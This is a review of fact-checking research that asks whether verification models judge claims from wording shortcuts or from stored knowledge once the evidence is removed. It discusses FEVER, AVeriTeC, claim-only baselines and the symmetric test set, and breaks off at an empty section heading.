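# Claim-only patterns or stored knowledge: what fact-checking models rely on when evidence is removed

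## The question and the two explanations

Automated fact-checking uses a language-processing model to judge whether a written claim is true. In the most studied version, the model receives the claim and some evidence, usually a few sentences from an encyclopedia, a scientific abstract or a news site. It returns one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). NEI is correct when the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, and returning it counts as abstention.

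These verdicts describe how a claim relates to a piece of text. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Endless River is an album by a band formed in 1967." The evidence is two sentences from Wikipedia, one identifying The Endless River as a studio album by Pink Floyd and the other dating the band's founding to 1965. Together they contradict the claim, so the verdict should be refuted. Without the second sentence, the remaining evidence is true and on topic but doesn't show when the band formed. A correct model then switches to NEI, even though the claim is still false and many readers could supply the year from memory.

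Developers who use large language models as verifiers now state these rules in the prompt. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to use only the supplied evidence and no outside knowledge. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) adds that missing information never counts as refutation. A text that gives a founding date of 1920 refutes a claim that the date was 1850, but a text with no date neither supports nor refutes it.

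Many models break the rule. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence was removed, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence as justification. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot reveal this failure because they leave the evidence in place. What does a model base its verdict on when the evidence is gone?

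### The origin of the claims

The answer depends partly on who wrote the claims and how. Most of the research uses FEVER, which Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, 2020) call the most popular and best-studied dataset for the task. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (*FEVER*, 2018) produced its 185,445 claims in two stages. Annotators first wrote short, single-fact claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered these claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more specific, making them more general, or replacing part of the content with something similar or something dissimilar. A similar substitution turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Barack Obama visited France". In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned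 the interface to discourage this.

In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim, knowing its Wikipedia page but not the original sentence. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label, known as gold evidence. They had to set aside their own knowledge. For example, they were advised to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI if they had only a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so anyone who trains a model on them has to choose text to pair with them. Thorne and colleagues used either a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page or a random sentence.

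*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that were already in public circulation. Annotators extracted the central claims from 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers. They then broke each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages, using pages older than the claim where possible. A second annotator, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, the team repeated the procedure with new annotators and discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again. The resulting dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 organisations and includes a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

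Nobody made these claims false by inserting a negation, so they should not show the wording habits of FEVER's annotators. The selection is biased in its own way, though, because journalists prefer to check claims that look wrong. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also ordered the training, development and test claims by date, so that a model whose pre-training data stopped before the test period could not have seen the answers. That safeguard no longer works for current models. The last test claims date from December 2021, and *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) evaluates models with training data from as late as February 2026.

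### Patterns in the wording, or facts in the weights

The first explanation is that the model bases its verdict on claim-only patterns. These are features of a claim's wording, such as a negation, that are associated with one verdict in the training data regardless of the evidence. A model that has learned such patterns needs no information about the people or things in the claim. The second explanation is that the model relies on parametric knowledge, meaning facts about those people and things stored in its weights during pre-training. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) named both causes in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, and Atanasova and colleagues later offered them as alternative explanations for models that keep their verdict after the evidence is removed.

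Small edits to a claim can help distinguish between the two explanations. Changing 1967 to 1965 in the Pink Floyd example makes the claim true but barely changes its wording. A model that relies on patterns should give both versions the same verdict, while one that relies on stored facts should switch from refuted to supported. An edit can also add a phrase typical of refuted claims without making the claim false. "The band behind The Endless River did not form in 1967" is true, but it contains "did not", which in FEVER appears mostly in refuted claims. A model that relies on patterns would call it refuted, and one that relies on stored facts would call it supported.

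The two are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. A model that exploits this phrase is using a claim-only pattern, because it has learned how one dataset distributes its labels. It might seem to draw on facts about writers, since the phrase concerns a nationality and a profession. Parametric knowledge comes from pre-training and would be there without any labelled claims.

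Names are especially important to the second explanation. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (2020) argues that the truth of most claims depends on the entities in them and the relations between those entities, and hardly on the phrasing. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation with tests of models pre-trained on text in which names had been replaced. The replacement software missed 10 to 13 per cent of the mentions, yet the models answered factual questions at a near-random level when they had no text to consult. Much of what a model stores about the world therefore seems to depend on having seen the names.

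### Three rivals

A model can keep its verdict for reasons that involve neither patterns nor stored facts. The simplest is that the remaining text still settles the claim, so the model is right not to abstain. Gold evidence in FEVER is meant to be sufficient, but it is far from complete. When Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search Wikipedia for every usable sentence, they found that the ordinary annotators had marked only 72 per cent of the evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. Such unmarked evidence is a serious problem for tests that supply a whole page and delete only the marked sentences, and a smaller one for tests that never show the model more than the gold evidence.

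Another possibility is that the model never learned to abstain. Deng and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune language models on claims with their evidence intact, so training never penalises a model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. FEVER does include NEI claims, but in the experiments of Thorne and colleagues, a classifier that had seen NEI claims only beside random sentences tended to treat related but uninformative text as support or refutation. Removing evidence leaves exactly that sort of text. Prompted models have a similar weakness. *LLMpedia* reports that without an explicit rule, a judge model confuses silence with refutation. If a model never learned to abstain, that explains why it does not answer NEI, but not why it keeps its old verdict instead of switching to the opposite one, so that must have another cause.

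The last rival explanation is that the model defaults to the most common label. In FEVER's training data, that label is "supported", which applies to 80,035 of 145,449 claims (55 per cent). In AVeriTeC it is "refuted", which applies to 57 per cent of the training claims and 61 per cent of the development claims. The default would thus produce opposite errors on the two datasets. It also provides a baseline for any result without evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had 53.2 per cent accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims without evidence. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61 per cent, so GPT-4o's score on its own does not prove that it used stored knowledge.

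### What each explanation predicts

In the first four rows of the table, the decisive evidence is missing. In the last row, the evidence is present but contradicts a well-known fact, for example by saying that Pink Floyd was founded in 1967.

| Case | Claim-only pattern | Parametric knowledge | Leftover evidence | No learned abstention | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim without tell-tale wording | No pull towards refuted; often supported | Refuted, if the fact is stored | Refuted if the remaining text contradicts the claim, otherwise NEI | Supported or refuted, never NEI | Supported after training on FEVER, refuted after AVeriTeC |
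| Claim about an obscure entity | Same verdict as for a famous entity in the same wording | NEI or a guess | Depends on the text alone | A decision, right only by chance | The common label |
| Claim with its names masked | Verdict persists | NEI or a guess | Verdict persists if the mask still links claim and text | A decision, right only by chance | The common label |
| Event after the training data ends | Same verdict as for an older event in the same wording | NEI, a guess or an outdated verdict | Depends on the text alone | A decision, right only by chance | The common label |
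| Evidence against a well-known fact | Verdict follows the wording | Verdict follows the stored fact | Verdict follows the evidence | Verdict follows the evidence | The common label, if the default overrides evidence |

The prediction about obscure entities assumes that models store little about them, which is plausible but has not been tested much. *Knowledgeless Language Models* makes the same assumption, because the names its software missed were mostly rare. The near-random scores it reports are consistent with the assumption, but an overall score reveals little about rare names in particular.

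Masking can remove too much or too little information. Suntwal and colleagues replaced names in FEVER with general tags such as "person" or "organization", and their classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4 to 76.2 per cent. When they numbered the tags, so that the same name received the same tag in claim and evidence, accuracy recovered to 82.3 per cent. Crude masking thus makes it harder for a model to compare the claim with the evidence, as well as to use stored facts. Masking only names also leaves phrases like "American Author" in place, and a specific enough description can still identify a person.

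Accuracy does drop on late events, as expected. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1 per cent on items from before 2024 to 48.7 per cent on the most recent ones. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, so missing knowledge may explain only part of the drop. A claim's date is also an imperfect guide to whether a model has the relevant knowledge. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cautions that a claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it.

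The final row can miss a model that uses its stored facts only when the evidence is insufficient. Walters and colleagues tested models on outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 such claims when it had to find the current Wikipedia page among search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b, from Alibaba, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt. Gemma's perfect score shows that it can follow evidence it is given, but not what it would do if the decisive sentence were deleted.

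### Why the cause matters

Stored facts are often correct, but they go out of date. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened no pages and confirmed the claim, though Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. It cited an old article on PayPal's site, so the search results may have contributed to the error along with the model's memory.

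A verdict based on a claim's wording can be right only by coincidence, because wording carries no information about the world. An example from Schuster and colleagues shows how relying on wording differs from relying on outdated stored facts. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won the tournament. A model with older stored facts would have called the claim supported, which was correct until she won. A model that had learned to associate "failed to" with refuted claims would have been wrong until the final and right afterwards, even though the model itself had not changed.

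The remedies differ too. A developer can remove a claim-only pattern by balancing the labels for each phrase in the training data, but this does not remove the stored facts. To stop a model from using those facts in place of evidence, the developer has to train it on cases where the claim is true and the fact is in the model's weights, but the correct verdict is still NEI.

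## Classifiers trained on claims alone

One way to look for claim-only patterns is to train a claim-only classifier. The experimenter deletes the evidence from every example, trains a new model on the claims and labels, and tests it on other claims from the same dataset. If wording and labels were unrelated and the model had no stored knowledge, it could do no better than always giving the most common label. Any accuracy above that level comes from the wording, stored facts or both.

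The practice of training classifiers on claims alone comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Fact verification has the same structure, with the evidence as premise, the claim as hypothesis and "not enough information" (NEI) in place of "neither". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls labelling a hypothesis without its premise ill-defined. Classifiers still do it better than chance, so the hypotheses themselves contain information about the labels.

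### The result on FEVER

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text encoder from Google, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It gave the correct verdict for 61.7 per cent of the claims in the development set, which has 6,666 claims for each of the three verdicts. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 33.3 per cent. Claims that are true or false by definition can be settled without evidence, but they are rare. Thorne and colleagues found 11 among 961 faulty predictions they checked by hand.

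NSMN, the leading system in a competition on FEVER, used evidence and scored 69.7 per cent, not far ahead of the claim-only classifier. Decomposable attention, an older model that also used evidence, scored only 52.1 per cent. Thorne and colleagues had reported the same score for it in a pipeline that had to search Wikipedia first, and the search found complete evidence for only 44 per cent of the supported and refuted claims. With the gold evidence, the model scored 80.8 per cent. Much of its shortfall against the claim-only classifier therefore came from poor search results.

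### Phrases that give the verdict away

To find out what BERT could have learned from, Schuster and colleagues ranked the two-word phrases, or bigrams, in FEVER's claims by how strongly each one goes with a verdict. The obvious measure is p(l|w), the share of a phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with label l. It favours rare phrases, since a phrase that occurs once has a share of 100 per cent for whatever label it happens to have. Local mutual information (LMI) also takes frequency into account:

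LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the proportion of all bigram occurrences that are phrase w in a claim with label l, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the phrase occurs with the label exactly as often as expected from p(l), and positive if it occurs more often.

For "did not" and the label refuted, p(l|w) is 0.83. Refuted claims make up 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, so p(l) is about 0.205. Schuster and colleagues count bigrams rather than claims, but this makes little difference if refuted claims are about as long as others. The ratio is 0.83 / 0.205, or about 4.05, so a claim containing "did not" is about four times as likely as usual to be refuted. Dividing the published LMI of 0.001478 by the natural logarithm of 4.05, which is 1.40, gives a p(w, l) of about 0.00106. This means that roughly one bigram in 950 is a "did not"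 in a refuted claim.

| Phrase | Verdict | Share of the phrase's occurrences with this verdict | Share of all training claims with this verdict | LMI (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refuted | 83% | 20.5% | 1,478 |
| yet to | Refuted | 90% | 20.5% | 721 |
| to be | Refuted | 50% | 20.5% | 438 |
| least one | Supported | 90% | 55.0% | 269 |
| american actor | Supported | 79% | 55.0% | 126 |
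| worked with | NEI | 40% | 24.5% | 221 |

"Yet to" is a more reliable sign of a refuted claim than "did not", but it ranks lower because it is less than half as common in refuted claims. The strongest phrases in the table all belong to refuted claims because most training claims are supported. Even a phrase that occurred only in supported claims would make a supported verdict just 1.8 times as likely as usual, compared with 4.9 times for the equivalent phrase in refuted claims.

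These associations help a model only if they also hold for claims it has not seen. In the development set, 90 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, up from 83 per cent in training. That is about the rise one would expect, because refuted claims make up a third of the development set and a fifth of the training set, so the phrase is just as informative as in training. "American actor" transfers less well: the share of its occurrences that are in supported claims drops from 79 to 45 per cent, while the different mix of labels would explain a drop to only about 61 per cent.

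The top bigrams do not explain all of BERT's accuracy. Schuster and colleagues estimate that 34.3 per cent of refuted claims in the development set, 32.8 per cent of supported claims and 16.2 per cent of NEI claims contain at least one of the thousand bigrams that best indicate their verdict. A rule that labelled all of these claims correctly and called everything else NEI would score at most 56 per cent. BERT scored about six points higher, so it must also have used something else, such as rarer phrases, longer patterns or facts.

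### Why false claims contained negations

Most phrases typical of refuted claims are negations. Schuster and colleagues attribute them to how FEVER's annotators turned true claims into false ones, and the annotation guidelines help explain why negation was so common.

Many false claims are hard to refute from Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues' annotators agreed that a list of someone's films or jobs is never complete, so a page that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that they are a lawyer. If a claim placed an actor in a film, the annotators could refute it only by showing that the actor was born after the film's release or debuted years later. An annotator who swapped one film, country or profession for another would therefore often produce an NEI claim. Negated claims avoid this difficulty. The guidelines give the example "Obama has never been to the UK before", which any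 sentence reporting his tour of the UK refutes.

"Did not" ranked first even though the annotation interface highlighted claims containing "not". Lower on the list are "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", which negate a statement without using "not". The highlighting may have encouraged annotators to write such phrases, which a classifier can learn just as easily.

Supported claims probably have their own characteristic phrases for a similar reason. One of the six permitted changes was to make a claim more general, and a true claim stays true when it becomes less specific. That would explain why "least one" (from "at least one") and "person who" are among the bigrams most typical of supported claims.

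### The test with word vectors

Stored facts could also have contributed to the claim-only result. Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, an older sentence encoder, because BERT had already learned facts from Wikipedia in pre-training. They trained two claim-only versions. One represented each word with a GloVe vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears in a large collection of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so the vectors contain some information about the world. The other version used random vectors, which contain none. The GloVe version scored 57.3 per cent and the random version scored 54.1 per cent.

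The version with random vectors thus kept 20.8 of the 24 points that the GloVe version gained over the 33.3 per cent baseline. It also had little opportunity to learn facts about the test claims during training, because Thorne and colleagues put all claims from any one Wikipedia page into the same part of the dataset. For example, "Will Ferrell" and "Wyatt Earp" are among the strongest NEI bigrams in the training claims, but neither occurs in the development claims. InferSent's accuracy must therefore have come mainly from the wording of the claims.

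The remaining 3.2 points may not come from facts either. GloVe gives words of similar meaning similar vectors, so a model that has learned what "refused" indicates can respond correctly to a synonym it has rarely seen. This knowledge of English makes a claim-only pattern easier to apply.

Schuster and colleagues conjectured from this test that world knowledge was not the main reason for the success of claim-only classifiers. The conclusion is well supported for InferSent but less so for BERT, which was pre-trained partly on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. BERT scored 7.6 points more than InferSent did with random vectors, and that difference could reflect stored facts, better handling of phrasing or a stronger architecture. BERT may also have reached the other 54 per cent differently, using stored facts to recognise false claims where InferSent needed a phrase such as "did not".

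Repeating the test on BERT would not show whether it relies on stored knowledge or claim-only patterns, because a BERT with random weights would lack both the facts and the grammar and word meanings learned in pre-training. Small edits to claims, like changing 1967 to 1965 in the Pink Floyd claim, would better isolate the effect of stored facts.

### Claims, evidence and both together

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, compared two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One received only the claim, and the other also received a second text, which in FEVER was the evidence. Their datasets included MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which contain claims that journalists had already checked. The two-label version of FEVER leaves out the NEI claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

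| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.50 | 88.93 |
| FEVER, two labels | 79.09 | 92.24 |
| MultiFC | 46.02 | 44.83 |
| Liar-Plus, all labels | 28.74 | 20.48 |
| Liar-Plus, two labels | 72.59 | 70.48 |

On FEVER, the evidence clearly helped. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with evidence than without it, so at least 27 per cent of the claims were classified correctly only with evidence. But the two accuracies add up to 150 per cent, so at least half of the claims were classified correctly both ways. Whether the model with evidence used it for those claims cannot be determined from the accuracies.

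Adding the second text lowered accuracy slightly on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, and by eight points when all of Liar-Plus's labels were used. Thorne and Vlachos explain that this text does not function as evidence in either dataset, so the model did not need it. They add that the patterns in FEVER come from annotators' shortcuts, whereas those in the other two datasets reflect political viewpoints. For example, a classifier might learn that claims about a certain policy are usually false. Such a pattern is much closer to a fact about the world than the phrase "did not" is, and RoBERTa may also have learned it in pre-training. Good claim-only accuracy on real-world claims therefore supports the wording explanation less strongly than the same result on FEVER does.

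Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained classifiers on the claim alone, the evidence alone, and both together. They used 13,581 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. The evidence was the text snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, excluding results from the site that had checked it. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then weights all labels equally, so that common ones do not dominate. On PolitiFact, BERT scored 0.282 with only the claim, 0.359 with only the snippets and 0.292 with both. On Snopes the three scores were almost equal, at 0.312, 0.321 and 0.313.

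A model that reasoned from evidence to verdict should have done best when given both the claim and the snippets. A model that sees only the snippets doesn't know which claim it is judging. Hansen and colleagues point out that if a search returned the same pages for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", an evidence-only model would have to give both claims the same verdict. Since the evidence-only model scored high, searches for true and false claims must return different kinds of text. A later paper with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), also concludes that models respond to features typical of fake news in the retrieved text.

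The text paired with FEVER's NEI claims can also reveal the verdict. In Thorne and colleagues' experiments, the decomposable attention model scored 88.0 per cent when NEI claims were paired with random sentences and 80.8 per cent when the same claims were paired with sentences from the closest page. Random sentences are usually off-topic, so the model could recognise NEI claims by the mismatch.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, examined this effect in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts. They trained DeBERTa, another encoder, several times, changing only the text paired with the NEI claims. After training with a placeholder for missing evidence, the model correctly labelled every NEI claim paired with the placeholder, but none of the 54 test claims paired with relevant but insufficient text. Training with random passages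 raised the latter figure to 22 per cent, and training with insufficient passages that closely resembled the claim raised it to 69 per cent.

RoBERTa's 88.93 per cent on FEVER may be partly due to the same effect, since Thorne and Vlachos paired NEI claims with random sentences from the closest page. The two-label comparison avoids this problem, and adding evidence still eliminated 63 per cent of the claim-only model's errors there, so evidence does help on FEVER.

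### Claim-only baselines on newer datasets

Researchers have continued to find strong claim-only results. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets. One dataset, ClimateCheck, pairs social-media claims about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. Longformer, an encoder they fine-tuned on the claims alone, had the highest accuracy on ClimateCheck, at 61.8 per cent. It beat two Llama 3.1 models that received evidence, as well as AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the two highest-ranked systems in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. Even logistic regression on the words of the claim did better than AIC CTU and SANCTUARY.

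Usmanova and colleagues take this as a sign that ClimateCheck's wording is closely associated with its labels. But retrieval was also poor, with SANCTUARY and AIC CTU finding only 12 and 10 per cent of the relevant abstracts in their first five results. Across the study, replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The claim-only models also had an advantage over the Llama models because only they were trained on ClimateCheck's labels. A claim-only model can score higher in such a comparison because the wording is very informative or because the other models receive almost no useful evidence.

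The other datasets support this reading. On SciFact, SANCTUARY found 65 per cent of the relevant abstracts and reached 70.2 per cent accuracy, while the claim-only encoders scored below 47 per cent. On ClimateFEVER, which checks real-world claims about the climate against Wikipedia, the best system with evidence reached 45 per cent, and Longformer reached 44.1 per cent without evidence.

Some recent datasets try to prevent claim-only success by design. *SciClaimEval* (2026) consists of claims from scientific papers, each with a table or figure as evidence. Its annotators created refuted examples by altering the evidence and leaving the claim unchanged. The original table can thus support a claim, while a copy with one changed cell refutes it. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), which describes a competition on this dataset, introduces pair accuracy, a measure that gives a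 system credit for a claim only if it judges the claim correctly against both versions of the evidence. A claim-only model gives the same answer both times, so its pair accuracy is zero.

### Patterns that a claim-only baseline misses

A score near chance is some evidence that a dataset is free of shortcuts, but not proof. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that models trained on SciFact's claims alone scored well above chance, probably because people had written the negations by hand. Models trained on claims generated and negated by software scored close to chance on the same test claims. The generated claims may contain fewer phrases that give away the label. But they also differ in style from SciFact's, as the thesis acknowledges, so the models could have learned patterns that did not occur in the test claims.

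Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated a more basic limitation in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using two artificial datasets built from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 NLI pairs whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers. For the first dataset, they made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees three identical sentences with different labels and can only guess, while a model that also sees the premise can read the label there.

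A premise-only model would immediately expose that trick, so the second dataset encodes the label in the combination of the two sentences. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. When the premise contains code word A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Each code word occurs with all three labels, so only the pair determines the label. A model given both sentences can score 100 per cent from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

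Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, a BERT-based classifier scored 70.1 per cent from the hypothesis alone and 88.28 per cent from both sentences. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6 per cent. The model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction after seeing only the word "camera" from the premise. In the training data, premises with cameras tend to describe smiling children, although a camera does not itself contradict crying.

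In fact verification, word overlap could serve the same function as the code words. A model that sees only the claim or only the evidence cannot tell how many words the two share, but a model that sees both can treat overlap as a sign of support. Altering the evidence, as *SciClaimEval* does, prevents a model from succeeding on the claim alone but does not prevent shortcuts of this kind.

### Available signals and used signals

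A high claim-only score shows that the claims contain enough information to predict many of the labels. It does not show that a model trained with evidence uses that information, because the claim-only classifier is a separate model that had only the claims to learn from. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a student whose practice material makes cheating possible. If the teacher removes the relevant text, the student has to cheat, but a student given the full text may still learn to do the task properly.

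Srikanth and Rudinger tested the idea on RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and on a related dataset in which a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. On SNLI, the model scored 70 per cent with the hypothesis alone and 91 per cent with both sentences. They then selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. In 600 of them, they rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, and left the other sentence untouched. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise the girl was in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise she was on the ox in the middle of the Sahara.

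A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old label and get nearly all of these examples wrong. On the edited SNLI examples, RoBERTa was right in 73 per cent of cases on average. Its accuracy was between 76 and 90 per cent for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42 per cent when a neutral example became an entailment. The word-counting model got 16 per cent. RoBERTa therefore used the premise in most cases, even though the shortcut was available. Its accuracy on ordinary examples was 91 per cent, so it may still have used the shortcut sometimes, but the edited premises may also have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that claim-only baselines and their equivalents can show that a model might be ignoring the context, but not that it is.

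The distinction between a signal being present and a model using it also applies to evidence. In Hansen and colleagues' experiment, the snippets alone predicted PolitiFact's verdicts better than the claims alone did. But the BERT model that received both lost hardly any accuracy when they removed its snippets, so it made little use of the signal in them.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It lists two common ways to test whether a model uses a cue: writing new examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, and using examples from annotators whose habits the model has not seen. It instead moves the cue within a single example and leaves everything else unchanged, so any change in the answer must be due to the cue. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking dataset that includes rewritten claims, also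 tested whether models exploited stylistic traces of the rewriting and found no strong evidence of a systematic effect.

Srikanth and Rudinger's edits supply a new context that supports a different answer. A model could pass that test by following whatever text it receives, yet still rely on the claim when the text neither supports nor contradicts it. The closest cases are the edits that made an example neutral, which RoBERTa labelled correctly 76 to 78 per cent of the time. However, SNLI's premises are anonymous image captions, so stored facts about particular people and places could hardly have led the model to a different label.

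## Tests with rewritten claims and evidence

FEVER's claims, unlike SNLI's captions, name actors, athletes and bands about whom a model may have stored facts. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues created the symmetric test set by rewriting some of these claims and their evidence so that a model could no longer do well from the claim alone.

### How the symmetric test set works

Each group of examples starts with a FEVER claim and its gold evidence, such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that calls Roth an English actor and director. An annotator then wrote a new claim that Roth is American and a new evidence sentence that supports it. Finally, Schuster and colleagues paired each claim with the other claim's evidence, which refutes it.

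The method also works for false claims. FEVER pairs the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" with a sentence about his 13 seasons with the team, which refutes it. The annotator paired the new claim "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" with the invented evidence "He played for the Giants and no other team", which refutes it. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two supported pairs.

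The test set has 239 such groups, or 956 pairs, none with the verdict NEI. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended verdict for 94 per cent, so faulty labels can explain only a small part of a large fall in accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three models trained on FEVER. NSMN's developers started from one of them, an older inference model called ESIM.

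| Model | FEVER development set, without NEI claims | Symmetric test set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 27.9 |

The result is repeatable. Schuster, Shah and colleagues report in the notes to the published data that BERT averaged 57.5 per cent over five training runs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1 per cent for another BERT model, which scored 85.6 per cent on FEVER's development set.

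### What a model that ignores the evidence would score

The meaning of these scores depends on whether they include the original pairs. Schuster and colleagues chose all 239 originals from claims that NSMN had classified correctly, so including them would raise its score to about 69 per cent.

The paper describes the scores as results on the "generated" pairs. These are almost certainly the three new pairs in each group, without the original, which makes 717 pairs in which at least one sentence is new. If the term covered only the 239 pairs in which both sentences are new, NSMN could not have scored the published 58.7 per cent, because 140 correct answers would give 58.6 per cent and 141 would give 59.0. A score of 421 out of 717 does give 58.7 per cent. So does 561 out of 956, the total with the original pairs included, but the notes to the data also use the heading "generated", and they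 give each group's three new pairs their own identification numbers.

A model that ignores the evidence gives each claim the same verdict both times the claim appears. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the model is right on two of the four pairs in a group, provided it never answers NEI. If it is right on every original pair, it is therefore right on only one of the three new pairs in each group. More generally, if it is right on a share a of the original pairs, it scores (2 − a)/3 on the new ones.

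For NSMN, a is 1 because of how Schuster and colleagues chose the originals. Its score of 58.7 per cent is 25 points above the one-third it would have scored without using the evidence, so the evidence affected many of its verdicts. If NSMN ignored the evidence in a share q of the groups, it could have scored at most 1 − 2q/3, so q is at most 62 per cent. The true share may be much lower, because a model can also use the evidence and still give the wrong verdict.

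Schuster and colleagues later released a larger version with 708 development and 712 test pairs. This version appears to include the originals, because both numbers are divisible by four but 712 is not divisible by three. A model that ignores the evidence would then score 50 per cent, and results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Pratapa, Jayanthi and Nerella (2020) tested KGAT, a model that combines several evidence sentences, in *Constrained Fact Verification for FEVER*, and it scored 28.0 per cent on the later version. A model that ignored the evidence and always chose between supported and refuted would get at least a third of the pairs right on either version, so ignoring the evidence does not by itself explain KGAT's score. KGAT must have answered NEI often, which is always wrong on this test set, or changed its verdict in the wrong direction.

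### Wording and stored facts lead to the same score

The calculation does not depend on why the model ignores the evidence. The next table compares two imaginary models. One judges claims by their wording and labels both supported, which is plausible because "american actor" occurs mostly in supported claims in FEVER's training data. The other has stored the fact that Roth is English.

| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict | Model that relies on wording | Model that relies on stored facts |
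|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth is English | Roth is English | Supported | Supported (right) | Supported (right) |
| Roth is American | Roth is American | Supported | Supported (right) | Refuted (wrong) |
| Roth is English | Roth is American | Refuted | Supported (wrong) | Supported (wrong) |
| Roth is American | Roth is English | Refuted | Supported (wrong) | Refuted (right) |

Both models score two out of four on the whole group and one out of three on the new pairs. The symmetric test set can therefore detect that a model ignores the evidence, but the total score cannot show whether the model uses claim-only patterns or parametric knowledge instead.

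The individual verdicts are more informative than the total. The model with stored facts is right whenever the evidence is true and wrong whenever it is fictional, while the other model's errors depend on the claim's wording. This difference could separate the explanations for Tim Roth, but not for Magic Johnson. Both the phrase "did not" and the fact that Johnson played for the Lakers suggest that the original claim about him is false, so both models would call it refuted, call the new claim supported, and make the same errors. A useful comparison would need to use only groups like Roth's, where an annotator changed a fact without adding or removing a negation.

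A high score is also ambiguous, because a model could get all four Roth pairs right by checking whether the same nationality appears in the claim and the evidence. This uses the evidence, but through a word-matching shortcut that a claim-only baseline also fails to detect.

### Hiding the names

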